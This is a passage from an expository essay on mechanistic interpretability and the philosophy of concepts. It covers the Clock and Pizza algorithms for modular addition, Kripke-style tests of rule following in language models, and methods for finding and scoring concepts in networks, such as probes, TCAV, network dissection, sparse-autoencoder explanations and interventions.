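Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the late version calculates its answers. It first represents each number as a point on a circle:

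$$a \mapsto (\cos wa, \sin wa), \qquad b \mapsto (\cos wb, \sin wb), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The whole number $k$, called the frequency, determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle. The network next combines the two points by means of the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

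Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$. The score is greatest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

On a clock face, for example, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so eight is at 240 degrees and six is at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of two. The answer 2 therefore scores $\cos 0° = 1$. The answers 1 and 3 are each 30 degrees away and score 0.87, while 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

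With 113 numbers on one circle, the runner-up would score 0.998, only slightly less than the right answer. The network avoids this by using five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding their scores. Two numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and interventions also support this account. The network did much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and better than before when they kept only those five. Replacing 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines did not change its accuracy.

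Later the same year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks reach the same answers by a different algorithm. They called the algorithm above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Their networks added modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the stage at which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, and it appeared to use the Clock. Another, whose attention the researchers fixed so that it couldn't vary with the input, appeared to use the Pizza. They explained that the Clock has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute.

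The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. For 8 + 6 on the clock face, the two points are $(-0.5, -0.87)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and their midpoint is $(-0.75, -0.43)$, which lies inside the circle at 210 degrees, half of 420. The midpoints for 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and every other pair with the answer 2 lie on the same line through the centre, and some fall on the centre itself. To find the answer, the network must identify the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

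The score for an answer $c$ is now

$$\left|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The Pizza's scores are therefore lower when the two numbers are further apart on the circle. For 8 + 6, the right answer scores 0.87 instead of 1. For 8 + 2, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. The algorithm can't distinguish between them.

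Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one of the Pizza network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the failures concentrated at particular distances between the inputs. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on another. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. With a single circle kept, the Pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm at once or used neither algorithm.

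### A disputed reverse engineering

Researchers have since revised this 2023 account. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles a method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about remainders. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, one can add them modulo 3, which gives 2, and modulo 4, which also gives 2. The answer is 2, the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases. A prime such as 59 or 113 does not split into smaller factors, but each circle still narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on it, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups.

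Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had made public. They looked at groups of neurons with the same frequency in the first layer after attention. In the supposed Clock network, the activations of such a group formed a filled disc, as expected from the Pizza, rather than the circle expected from the Clock. Their measures also barely distinguished between the two kinds of attention in hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. On this view, the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured are in how networks carry out one algorithm.

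The revision isn't settled either. The geometrical argument assumes that each neuron in the layer roughly adds one wave in $a$ to one wave in $b$, though this assumption has good experimental support. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) still describes the algorithm for modular addition as fully reverse-engineered, as Nanda and colleagues did in 2023. Nobody disputes that both networks use circles and waves, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar trigonometry in an image generator that learned to add numbers given as pictures.

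Part of the disagreement is about when two procedures count as the same. McCracken and colleagues compare the case to programs that search a network of links but store their lists of places to visit in different ways. Two such programs do the same thing if only the general method matters, but someone who wants to predict where each will fail may count them as different. The Pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers, which matters for predictions, so it can be useful to distinguish the two algorithms even if a more abstract description covers both.

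### What the weights leave open

An examiner can determine exactly which function the modular-addition network computes by checking all 12,769 cases. For some small networks, researchers can use a proof instead of checking cases. Which procedure the modular-addition network uses is harder to determine, but it is also an empirical question, and recent work has made progress on it without changing anyone's view of the function.

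Neither result supplies a standard of correctness. Suppose the network answers 8 for the inputs 40 and 80, although their sum, 120, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 113. Its weights are the same whether we say that it adds modulo 113 and makes one mistake, or that it flawlessly computes a function that differs from addition modulo 113 only for that pair of inputs.

Even an examiner who knows the network's procedure has to bring in addition as the goal before calling any of its outputs failures. Suppose the network generally uses the Pizza, and the wrong answer occurs where the midpoints lie close to the centre. It is natural to say that the network is adding and that its method breaks down there. This is often the more useful description, because it is short and predicts where other failures will occur. But an equally accurate description of the same procedure could treat those outputs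 as part of what the network does.

The network's makers labelled every training pair with its sum modulo 113, so they wanted it to learn modular addition. But Kripke's sceptic would ask what fact about the makers shows that they meant addition when they chose the labels.

The weights also leave open what the network's symbols stand for. The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, so nothing in the input is a numeral. *The Discrete-Log Clock* concerns networks that multiply, and the mathematics behind it shows how much this can matter. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are

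$$2^0 = 1, \quad 2^1 = 2, \quad 2^2 = 4, \quad 2^3 = 3$$

Modulo 5, 4 is $2^2$ and 3 is $2^3$, so one can multiply 4 by 3 by adding the exponents 2 and 3. The total is 5, which is 1 modulo 4, and $2^1$ is 2, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. These exponents are called discrete logarithms. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, networks that learn to multiply turn multiplication into addition in this way. Their calculations had looked disorderly because researchers had analysed them with a mathematical tool suited to addition.

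A network could have four input symbols and the same four symbols as outputs. An examiner who reads the symbols as 0, 1, 2 and 3 may find that it adds modulo 4. Another who reads them as 1, 2, 4 and 3 will find that the same network multiplies modulo 5. Both will predict every output correctly. As in Quine's example of rabbits and attached rabbit parts, the examiners can't settle the choice from the weights, though they may easily settle it by looking at how people use the network.

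### Kripke's challenge as a test of generalization

Barman and colleagues turn Kripke's argument into a way of evaluating language models. They propose testing whether a model can state a general rule and then apply it to new cases, and whether it can apply a rule repeatedly to its own output. They tried this on ten open models, including some from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, but the ten are not the strongest models available.

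In one experiment, the models were given school word problems, such as one about a woman who collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Each model had to write a general formula using letters supplied for the quantities, which for this problem is $(a-b-c)d$. It then had to apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure but a different setting and different numbers. Two versions of Qwen3 solved almost the same share of the new problems directly, 91.6% for the larger and 90.2% for the smaller. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger solved 86.9% and the smaller 72.0%, a much wider gap than ordinary test scores had shown.

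The formula was often right when the answer was wrong. The larger model wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It answered 181 of these correctly with the original range of numbers, but only 90 when the researchers extended the range.

Another experiment gave the models a rule for adding long numbers column by column. The larger Qwen3 model got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 82% to zero. Barman and colleagues see such declines as evidence that the models have not mastered the rule, but a decline alone is weak evidence. A system that follows the rule but makes an error in about 2% of its steps would get 90% of five-digit sums right and about 48% of 35-digit sums, which is not far above Qwen3's result. A similar calculation for Llama predicts 25%, so a steady error rate can't explain its fall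 to zero.

Barman and colleagues' experiments with retrained models give clearer evidence. A small Llama model trained to add numbers of up to 15 digits got 94% of those sums right, but only 0.1% of sums with 16- or 17-digit numbers. This is about as close to quus as one could expect to find in practice, since the model's answers mostly match addition up to a boundary and almost never do beyond it. The researchers acknowledge that longer numbers test both the ability to represent the number and the ability to apply the rule, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

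They also checked whether the models followed the steps they were given. Of the larger Qwen3 model's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct sequence of steps. This is good evidence that the model often departed from the supplied procedure, but it does little to show whether the model was adding. The Clock and the Pizza would fail this test too, because neither adds column by column.

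The proposal helps to locate failures, but it doesn't answer Kripke. Barman and colleagues criticise earlier tests of fixed rules on new data because passing them shows only mastery of another finite set of uses. The same is true of passing tests on 214 word problems and sums of up to 35 digits. A model could pass all of these and still answer 5 to every sum with 36 digits. Barman and colleagues also present the difficulty mainly as one of justifying the expectation that a pattern will continue. More tests, or access to the weights, can reduce uncertainty about whether it will, but Kripke's sceptic already grants the complete pattern of responses and asks what makes some of them correct.

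### Seo's argument from Kant

Seo reaches a sceptical conclusion by a different argument. Kant held that a definition of an empirical concept is never complete, because it includes only as many features as people need to tell the thing apart from others. One person might define gold by its colour, weight and chemical properties, and another by its colour alone. Seo infers that nobody can specify everything a word does, and that there is therefore no definitive criterion for deciding whether a machine has implemented a concept.

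Seo adds that even a complete definition wouldn't be enough. A language model can use the word "I" as fluently as a person does, but some of what the concept does may never show up in language. To illustrate, Seo trained a network on video in which both a ball and the camera were moving, so that judging the ball's speed required separating its motion from the observer's own. An animal chasing its prey has to do something similar. The experiment gives an example of an ability that a conversation might not test, but it establishes little about selves, and Seo does not claim that it demonstrates self-consciousness.

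Seo's argument from definitions applies to fewer concepts than Kripke's. Kant thought that mathematical concepts can have complete definitions, and "addition modulo 113" has one. Seo's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that an examiner can test a network for that concept, whereas Kripke's sceptic raises the same question about addition as about gold.

The argument does support the claim that no test could conclusively show that a machine has an empirical concept, such as the human concept of gold. But it would apply equally to testing a person, and people can still find out who understands the word "gold". An incomplete definition can still rule things out. If a machine calls every yellow object gold, including bananas, it doesn't have the concept, even if people are unsure whether Waismann's substance, which resembles gold but emits a new kind of radiation, counts as gold.

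Seo's question is also about whether a network shares a human concept, which may be unclear even when the network's own criterion is definite. Suppose an image classifier outputs "gold" exactly when the average colour of the pixels falls within a fixed range. Anyone with the weights could state that condition in full, and a photograph of a brass doorknob would be enough to show that it differs from our criterion for gold.

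## How are a concept's criteria found inside a network?

Few networks have a criterion as easy to read off the weights as the gold classifier's. An examiner usually has to find the part of the network that carries a concept, then work out when that part responds. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes two tests for whether a part, such as a neuron or a direction, represents a concept. The coactivation test requires the part to be active when the input is an instance of the concept. The functional role test requires that removing or changing the part also removes or changes what the concept contributes to the network's predictions.

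Coactivation, as Freiesleben states it, isn't enough to identify a criterion, because a neuron that is active on every picture is active on every picture of a dog. The part of the network being examined must also be inactive on pictures without dogs. A part that passes only this stricter test may still be just a symptom that the network is using its criterion for "dog".

### Reading a concept with a probe

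Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, trained probes on a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as "kitchen" and "street". A linear probe using only the 64 numbers from one late layer could tell with 92% accuracy whether a new picture showed paper towels, although the network has no label for them. But the researchers collected the pictures through Google Images, so the probe may have learned to detect something like the white backgrounds of product photographs.

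A probe's high accuracy also means little without a comparison, because a flexible probe can learn distinctions that the network hasn't learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The examiner gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be an A and "table" always a B, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success is due to the probe. If a probe distinguishes nouns from verbs with 95% accuracy but gets 90% on the arbitrary labels, the 95% is only weak evidence that the network has learned the distinction.

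Even a probe that does far better than its control may be reading information that the network never uses. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, where $h_2$ is 1 for pictures of dogs and 0 for everything else. If the rest of the network computes

$$\text{score} = 3h_1 + 0h_2$$

then a probe can read "dog" off $h_2$ perfectly, although changing $h_2$ would never change the score. Barez and colleagues describe the years from 2016 to 2019 as a period in which probes produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations. Most such findings leave open which of the catalogued information the networks use.

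Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, goes some way towards answering this. Been Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018. The examiner trains a linear probe and takes the direction $\phi$ perpendicular to the boundary it has drawn, pointing towards the examples of the concept. The examiner then adds a little of $\phi$ to the activations and looks at the score $f$ for some output label:

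$$f(h(x) + \varepsilon\phi) - f(h(x))$$

A positive difference means that, for this input, a little more of the concept makes the label more likely. Freiesleben reports that Kim and colleagues found that one classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and another associated aprons with women.

This is evidence that the direction affects the output, but a feature can affect the output without being a criterion. For example, red can raise the score for "fire engine" without being necessary or sufficient for the label. The direction also depends on which examples the examiner chooses, as any probe does. However, Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, sees an advantage in letting users supply as many and as varied examples as they like.

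### Finding a label for a neuron

One can also begin with a neuron and look for a concept that fits it. Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses pictures in which people have marked the pixels that belong to various colours, textures, parts and objects. It applies to networks whose units each produce a map of where in the picture they respond. The examiner keeps only a unit's strongest responses, and compares the region $A$ that they cover with the region $B$ that people marked for a concept:

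$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The "intersection over union" of two regions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04.

Freiesleben objects that this threshold is surprisingly low. If $A$ and $B$ contain 100 pixels each, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough to pass, since 8/192 is 0.042. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues show reach only about 0.30, which in this example would be an overlap of 46 pixels. About three-quarters of the concepts matched no unit, while in one network up to 37 units matched "aeroplane". The matches aren't accidental, because they became worse when the researchers replaced the units with rotated mixtures of them. But they show only that a unit tends to respond where people see aeroplanes, not that it responds to all aeroplanes and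 nothing else.

Räz raises another difficulty, from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen. The best explanation on a limited list may be false, because the true one may not be on the list. The unit that might be detecting tubes with wings will get the label "aeroplane" if the list includes aeroplanes but not tubes with wings.

Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas (2020) extended the list by joining labels with "and", "or" and "not". A neuron that responds to both cats and cars can then have the label "cat or car", which fits it better than either label alone. But with enough uses of "or", a label can fit any finite set of pictures by listing what is in them, so the more complicated a label is, the more it needs testing on new pictures.

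Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, look for "and" conditions in the input, without assigning labels to neurons. In the sentence "he is a green hand", the words "green hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. To measure what the combination adds, the researchers mask words and compare the network's scores $v$:

$$I(\text{green, hand}) = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

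Here $v(\text{green})$ is the score when only "green" is visible. If the four scores for "beginner" are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the combination contributes 0.7. The same formula extends to larger combinations, such as eyes, nose and mouth for "face".

Li and Zhang acknowledge that the contributions of all the combinations add up to the network's score for mathematical reasons, so the sum is no evidence that the network has learned any of them. They therefore checked whether a few combinations account for most of the score. In the networks they trained, only about 20 to 80 combinations had a considerable effect on the score for a given input, and the same ones tended to recur across inputs of one class. This is reasonable evidence that the networks respond to conjunctions. But the researchers decide in advance what the parts are, and each combination only raises or lowers a score.

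### Testing the label on new pictures

Dalal and colleagues used a formal reasoning method called concept induction to find labels for neurons. For each of the 64 neurons in their scene network, they collected the pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in each picture. A program then searched about two million classes, taken from Wikipedia, for a description that was true of the first group and false of the second. The description could combine two classes with "and". For neuron 1, the program proposed "crosswalk".

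A close fit to these pictures turned out to mean little. The label "paper towels and jar" for neuron 60 classified 99.9% of them correctly, but when the researchers collected 87 new pictures with that label, none activated the neuron. One likely reason is that very few of the original pictures activated some neurons strongly. If there are 3 pictures in the first group and 1,000 in the second, a description that is true of nothing at all is right about 1,000 of the 1,003. (The probe for paper towels did well on the same layer, so the information was present there but not in the neuron that had the label.)

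The researchers therefore searched Google Images for each label and considered it confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures activated the neuron. Labels for 20 neurons passed. The researchers then tested these labels on pictures they had held back. Of 47 crosswalk pictures, 43 (91.5%) activated neuron 1, compared with 28.9% of the pictures for other labels. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group of pictures ranks higher by activation than chance would explain, gave p < 0.00001 for neuron 1.

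This is strong evidence that the neuron responds more to crosswalks than to most other things, but poor evidence that "crosswalk" is the condition for its response. Several other pictures that activated it show roads, and some show plants. When the researchers searched for "bushes, bush", 48% of the pictures they found activated it. "Street scene", a label they got from GPT-4, did about as well.

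The rule for confirming a label also leaves out false alarms, where the neuron activates although the concept is absent. "Building" passed for neuron 0, but in the later test 81% of building pictures and 73% of other pictures activated that neuron, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Dalal and colleagues recognise the problem, and for some labels they also estimate how often false alarms occur.

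### Scoring a written explanation

For language models, researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders, using other language models to write the labels. An explainer model reads excerpts of text on which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of dogs". A judge model then receives only the description and some new excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score as the share of excerpts that the judge classifies correctly. An excerpt counts as activating the feature if the feature's activation is above zero anywhere in it.

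Precision and recall give more information than this share. Suppose an examiner tests "mentions of dogs" on 100 excerpts. Thirty mention dogs, 40 activate the feature, and 24 do both. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{24}{30} = 0.80, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{24}{40} = 0.60$$

Six excerpts mention dogs but leave the feature silent, perhaps because they only name a breed. Mentioning dogs is therefore not sufficient to activate it. Sixteen excerpts activate the feature without mentioning dogs, perhaps because they are about wolves, so mentioning dogs isn't necessary either. If precision and recall were both 1, the feature would be active exactly when the description applied, at least on the excerpts tested. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

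$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.69$$

(Some papers exchange the two terms. Dalal and colleagues use "recall" for the share of crosswalk pictures that activate the neuron, because they treat the neuron as predicting the label rather than the label as predicting the neuron.)

The early results were poor. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small language model by later standards. GPT-4 then predicted the neurons' activations from the explanations, and about 1,700 neurons scored at least 0.8 for how closely the predictions followed the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues sampled 300 of these top-rated explanations. For each one, they had another model write sentences containing words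 that fit the explanation, and they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron.

On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50, and F1 was 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to a sentence about a class every Wednesday evening but not to a sentence about Thursday. It also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 explanations, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not indicate an explanation's quality.

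Huang and colleagues explain how a bad explanation can get a good score. The original test used ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Its precision is about 0.5. The test can reveal this only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is

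$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

so the faulty explanation passes about 99.5% of the time.

Their experiment also shows why probes need controls. F1 rose to 0.73 when they trained a probe on 16 neurons whose explanations resembled the one they were testing, but it was 0.69 with 16 neurons chosen at random from a layer. Most of the apparent success therefore did not depend on which neurons GPT-4 had picked.

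*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports better figures, but they measure something different from the earlier 0.56, so they don't show how far the field has advanced. Language models turned some of the paper's feature descriptions into regular expressions, which are exact patterns that a computer can search for in text. About half of these descriptions reached an F1 score of at least 0.995. The rest were too broad to varying degrees, with high recall but lower precision. The paper describes this check as informal, and it covered only a subset of features from an autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma models. Descriptions that convert neatly into text patterns are also likely to be easy ones. Still, the result shows that people can state the conditions for some features almost exactly.

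Descriptions are too broad partly because of the excerpts explainers are given. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom", but only when "Hello" comes before it. If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the available text, the explainer will probably write just "Tom", and this description will score perfectly because the test uses the same text. An examiner could expose the error by testing the feature on "Goodbye Tom", much as Carnap's linguist describes a unicorn because there are none to point at.

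Researchers have begun to choose harder excerpts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each explanation on excerpts that include some where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) addresses the case where many features have the same description, and proposes a score that measures how often a judge can distinguish text that activates one feature from text that activates its close relatives. A correction that needs less computation divides the detection score by the number of features that share the description, so if 20 features are all described as "legal terms", a score of 0.9 becomes 0.045. That seems too harsh if the 20 features respond to the same thing, but it is fair if the examiner wants the description to identify one of them.

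All these scores concern coactivation. Even an explanation with perfect precision and recall would leave open whether the network does anything with the feature.

### Removing, adding and swapping

An examiner can test a representation's functional role by intervening on it. Removing the representation shows whether the output depends on it. Adding it to an input that lacks it shows whether it is enough to produce the expected output. Swapping in its value from another input is the most specific of these tests, because the examiner can predict what the new output should be.

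Huang and colleagues used swaps to test GPT-4's explanations. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons carry the year in a form that the network uses, one can run the network on "The year after 2000 is", record their values, and insert these into the run about 2023. The network should now answer "2001". In symbols, for a base input $b$, a source input $s$ and a neuron $a$,

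$$\text{output}(b \text{ with } a \text{ set to } a(s)) = \text{output}(s)$$

They tried this on tasks such as putting verbs into the past tense and naming the capital of a country. Neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the relevant concept mostly did no better than neurons chosen at random. Those labelled as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons the researchers picked by checking which ones were active on the relevant words. Changing a whole layer had clear effects, especially in the first layer, where the best-correlated 20% of neurons, still hundreds of them, accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

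A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Freiesleben describes a follow-up to network dissection in which removing units that seemed to detect a concept reduced accuracy on the related class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little to the network's ability to detect aeroplanes, and counts this against the claim that they represent the concept. But the units may duplicate one another's function. If so, removing one would have little effect even though the network depends on the group, and only an experiment that removed all 37 could show whether their combined effect is large.

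Even a successful intervention may be weak evidence of how the network normally works, because adding a large amount of a direction can produce activations that no real input would cause. Swapped values at least come from a real input, but their combination with the other activations may be new. Interventions also show only what a representation does once it is active, not which inputs activate it. An examiner who can change the network's label for a cat picture to "dog" by adding a direction still doesn't know whether a wolf would activate that direction, so finding a criterion requires both of Freiesleben's tests.

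### Where the boundary lies

All these methods produce numbers that vary by degree, so someone has to decide how much activation counts. Huang and colleagues count anything above zero. Bau and colleagues keep only a unit's strongest responses. To choose pictures for labelling a neuron, Dalal and colleagues set cut-offs at 80% and 20% of the neuron's maximum activation and leave out the pictures that fall between them. This resembles Carnap's two conditions with a zone of indeterminacy, except that the researchers chose the zone.

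The choice of cut-off can change the result greatly. Neuron 43 in their network is labelled "central reservation", the strip that divides the two sides of a main road. In the test with held-back pictures, it was active on 97.5% of the pictures for that label and 85.4% of the others. When the researchers counted only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum, the second figure fell to 19.7%, so most of its activations on the other pictures were weak. A stricter cut-off makes the label look more accurate, but probably also excludes some real central reservations.

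Explanations of a feature often favour its strongest activations. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), the instructions for judging a feature treat the text with the highest activation as primary evidence and other text above a threshold as supporting evidence. This helps to find the feature's main theme, but it can make the feature look more precise than it is. Suppose a feature activates at 8 on Labradors, 3 on wolves and 1 on foxes. An explainer that sees only the strongest cases will write "dogs", even though the feature activates on all three animals. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses examples from every quarter of a feature's nonzero activations, from weakest to strongest.

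A sparse autoencoder's features have zero strength on most inputs because the training of this second network pushes most strengths to zero. Zero may therefore look like a natural cutoff, but the original network has no corresponding threshold.

Another approach avoids cut-offs by testing only the order of activations. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests explanations of 1,000 visual features this way, using five pairs of pictures for each. A separate model, GPT-5.6-Terra, is given the explanation and predicts which picture in each pair activates the feature more. An explanation might lead to the right prediction for every pair and still leave open where the concept stops applying, just as ranking people by height doesn't settle who is tall.

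An intervention may locate a cut-off that matters to the network. The examiner raises the feature gradually and records the point at which the output changes to "dog". But this point may depend on the rest of the activations. Suppose the network outputs "dog" when

$$2d + c > 7$$

where $d$ is the strength of a dog feature and $c$ the strength of a collar feature. When $c$ is 3, $d$ has to exceed 2. When there is no collar, $d$ has to exceed 3.5. The label "dog" has a sharp boundary in this example, but the dog feature has no single cut-off of its own. An examiner who reports one has either fixed the context or averaged over many contexts.

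### Conditions for which people have no words

Nearly every method so far describes a network's concept with a human word or phrase, but a network may use conditions that people have no words for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect differences even where the concepts seem to match. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a new name would remind researchers that the neuron probably doesn't track quite what people mean by sentiment.

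Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, calls part of a network a functional concept proxy if it plays the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks but not in some task outside that set. For example, a network's proxy for "dog" might sort photographs as well as the human concept does, but lack the connections to legs, fur and ears needed for a new kind of problem. This definition doesn't assume that networks have concepts.

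Boge's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching. Networks can succeed for similarly bad reasons, as when a classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found a real and reliable pattern that no human concept fits.

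There is some evidence for such patterns. Adding noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier change its answer from "panda" to "gibbon", so its criteria for a gibbon differ from people's. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019, according to Freiesleben, that networks often rely on such patterns because they also predict the right label in ordinary pictures. In chess, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. The experiment supports the objection, since the concepts were new to experts, but it also shows that people can learn some of them.

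The objection affects some methods more than others. A probe needs labelled examples, so it cannot find a concept nobody has thought of, and network dissection and concept induction are limited to the classes they are given. A sparse autoencoder can isolate a feature that has no name, and interventions work on that feature as well as on any other. Describing the feature is harder. If the nearest available phrase is "dogs", an explainer is likely to write "dogs", and only the mismatches in precision and recall will show that the description is wrong.

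One reply is that people can describe a new concept by combining old words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but argue that communication would suffer, as it would if nobody could say "house" and had to describe one every time. That argument is about convenience, and an accurate description, however long, would be enough for an examiner who wants to know the criterion. Another reply is that networks will come to share our concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen instead, because a machine that surpasses people can do things people don't yet know how to do.

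Ordinary words may also be poorly suited to describing even familiar concepts. Huang and colleagues point to the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the explanations by Bills and colleagues contain the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language, which would remove the ambiguity. A program can also state a condition that has no name, although the program may be too long for anyone to understand.

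Hewitt and colleagues add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In one experiment, a Gemma model wrote several answers to each of many requests and scored them itself. The researchers then trained a new word to mean whatever distinguished its highest-scoring answers from its lowest. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this new sense, the model scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for extremely "not good" answers. When asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, the model refused to provide one, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers.

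The difference in scores is small, partly because the model gives nearly everything a 4. The refusal is more informative, since it reveals something about the model's standard that the English word "good" would have hidden. But the new word only refers to the standard without stating it. Someone can use the word successfully without knowing what the standard is, just as people could talk about gold before anyone knew about atomic numbers.

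## Do the criteria stay the same across tasks, methods and training runs?

An examiner can look for a language model's criterion for "haiku" by asking it to define the word or by asking it whether a particular poem is a haiku. If the model defines the word correctly but misclassifies the poem, the examiner has to decide which answer shows the criterion, or whether the model has a single criterion at all. A similar question arises when two ways of reading a network's activations give different results.

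### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compares how models define 32 concepts with how they use them. The concepts come from literature, game theory and psychology, and include slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, all now old, defined each concept, then classified examples, wrote their own, and edited passages to fit or not fit the concept.

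The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But on the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and misclassified slightly more than a quarter of the examples. (The paper reports the last figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that 1 corresponds to guessing.) GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

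Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after villages that supposedly consisted only of facades. They explain why exams don't usually have this problem with people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, so a few questions expose the mistake. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if someone counts $x$ as a haiku and 0 if not, let $f^*$ be the correct classification, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the classifications that people actually arrive at. A set of questions $S$ is enough to test people if, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

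$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A network may learn a classification outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, and could then pass the exam with the wrong concept. Kripke's quus example shows that a person could in principle do this too, but people don't seem to learn concepts like quus.

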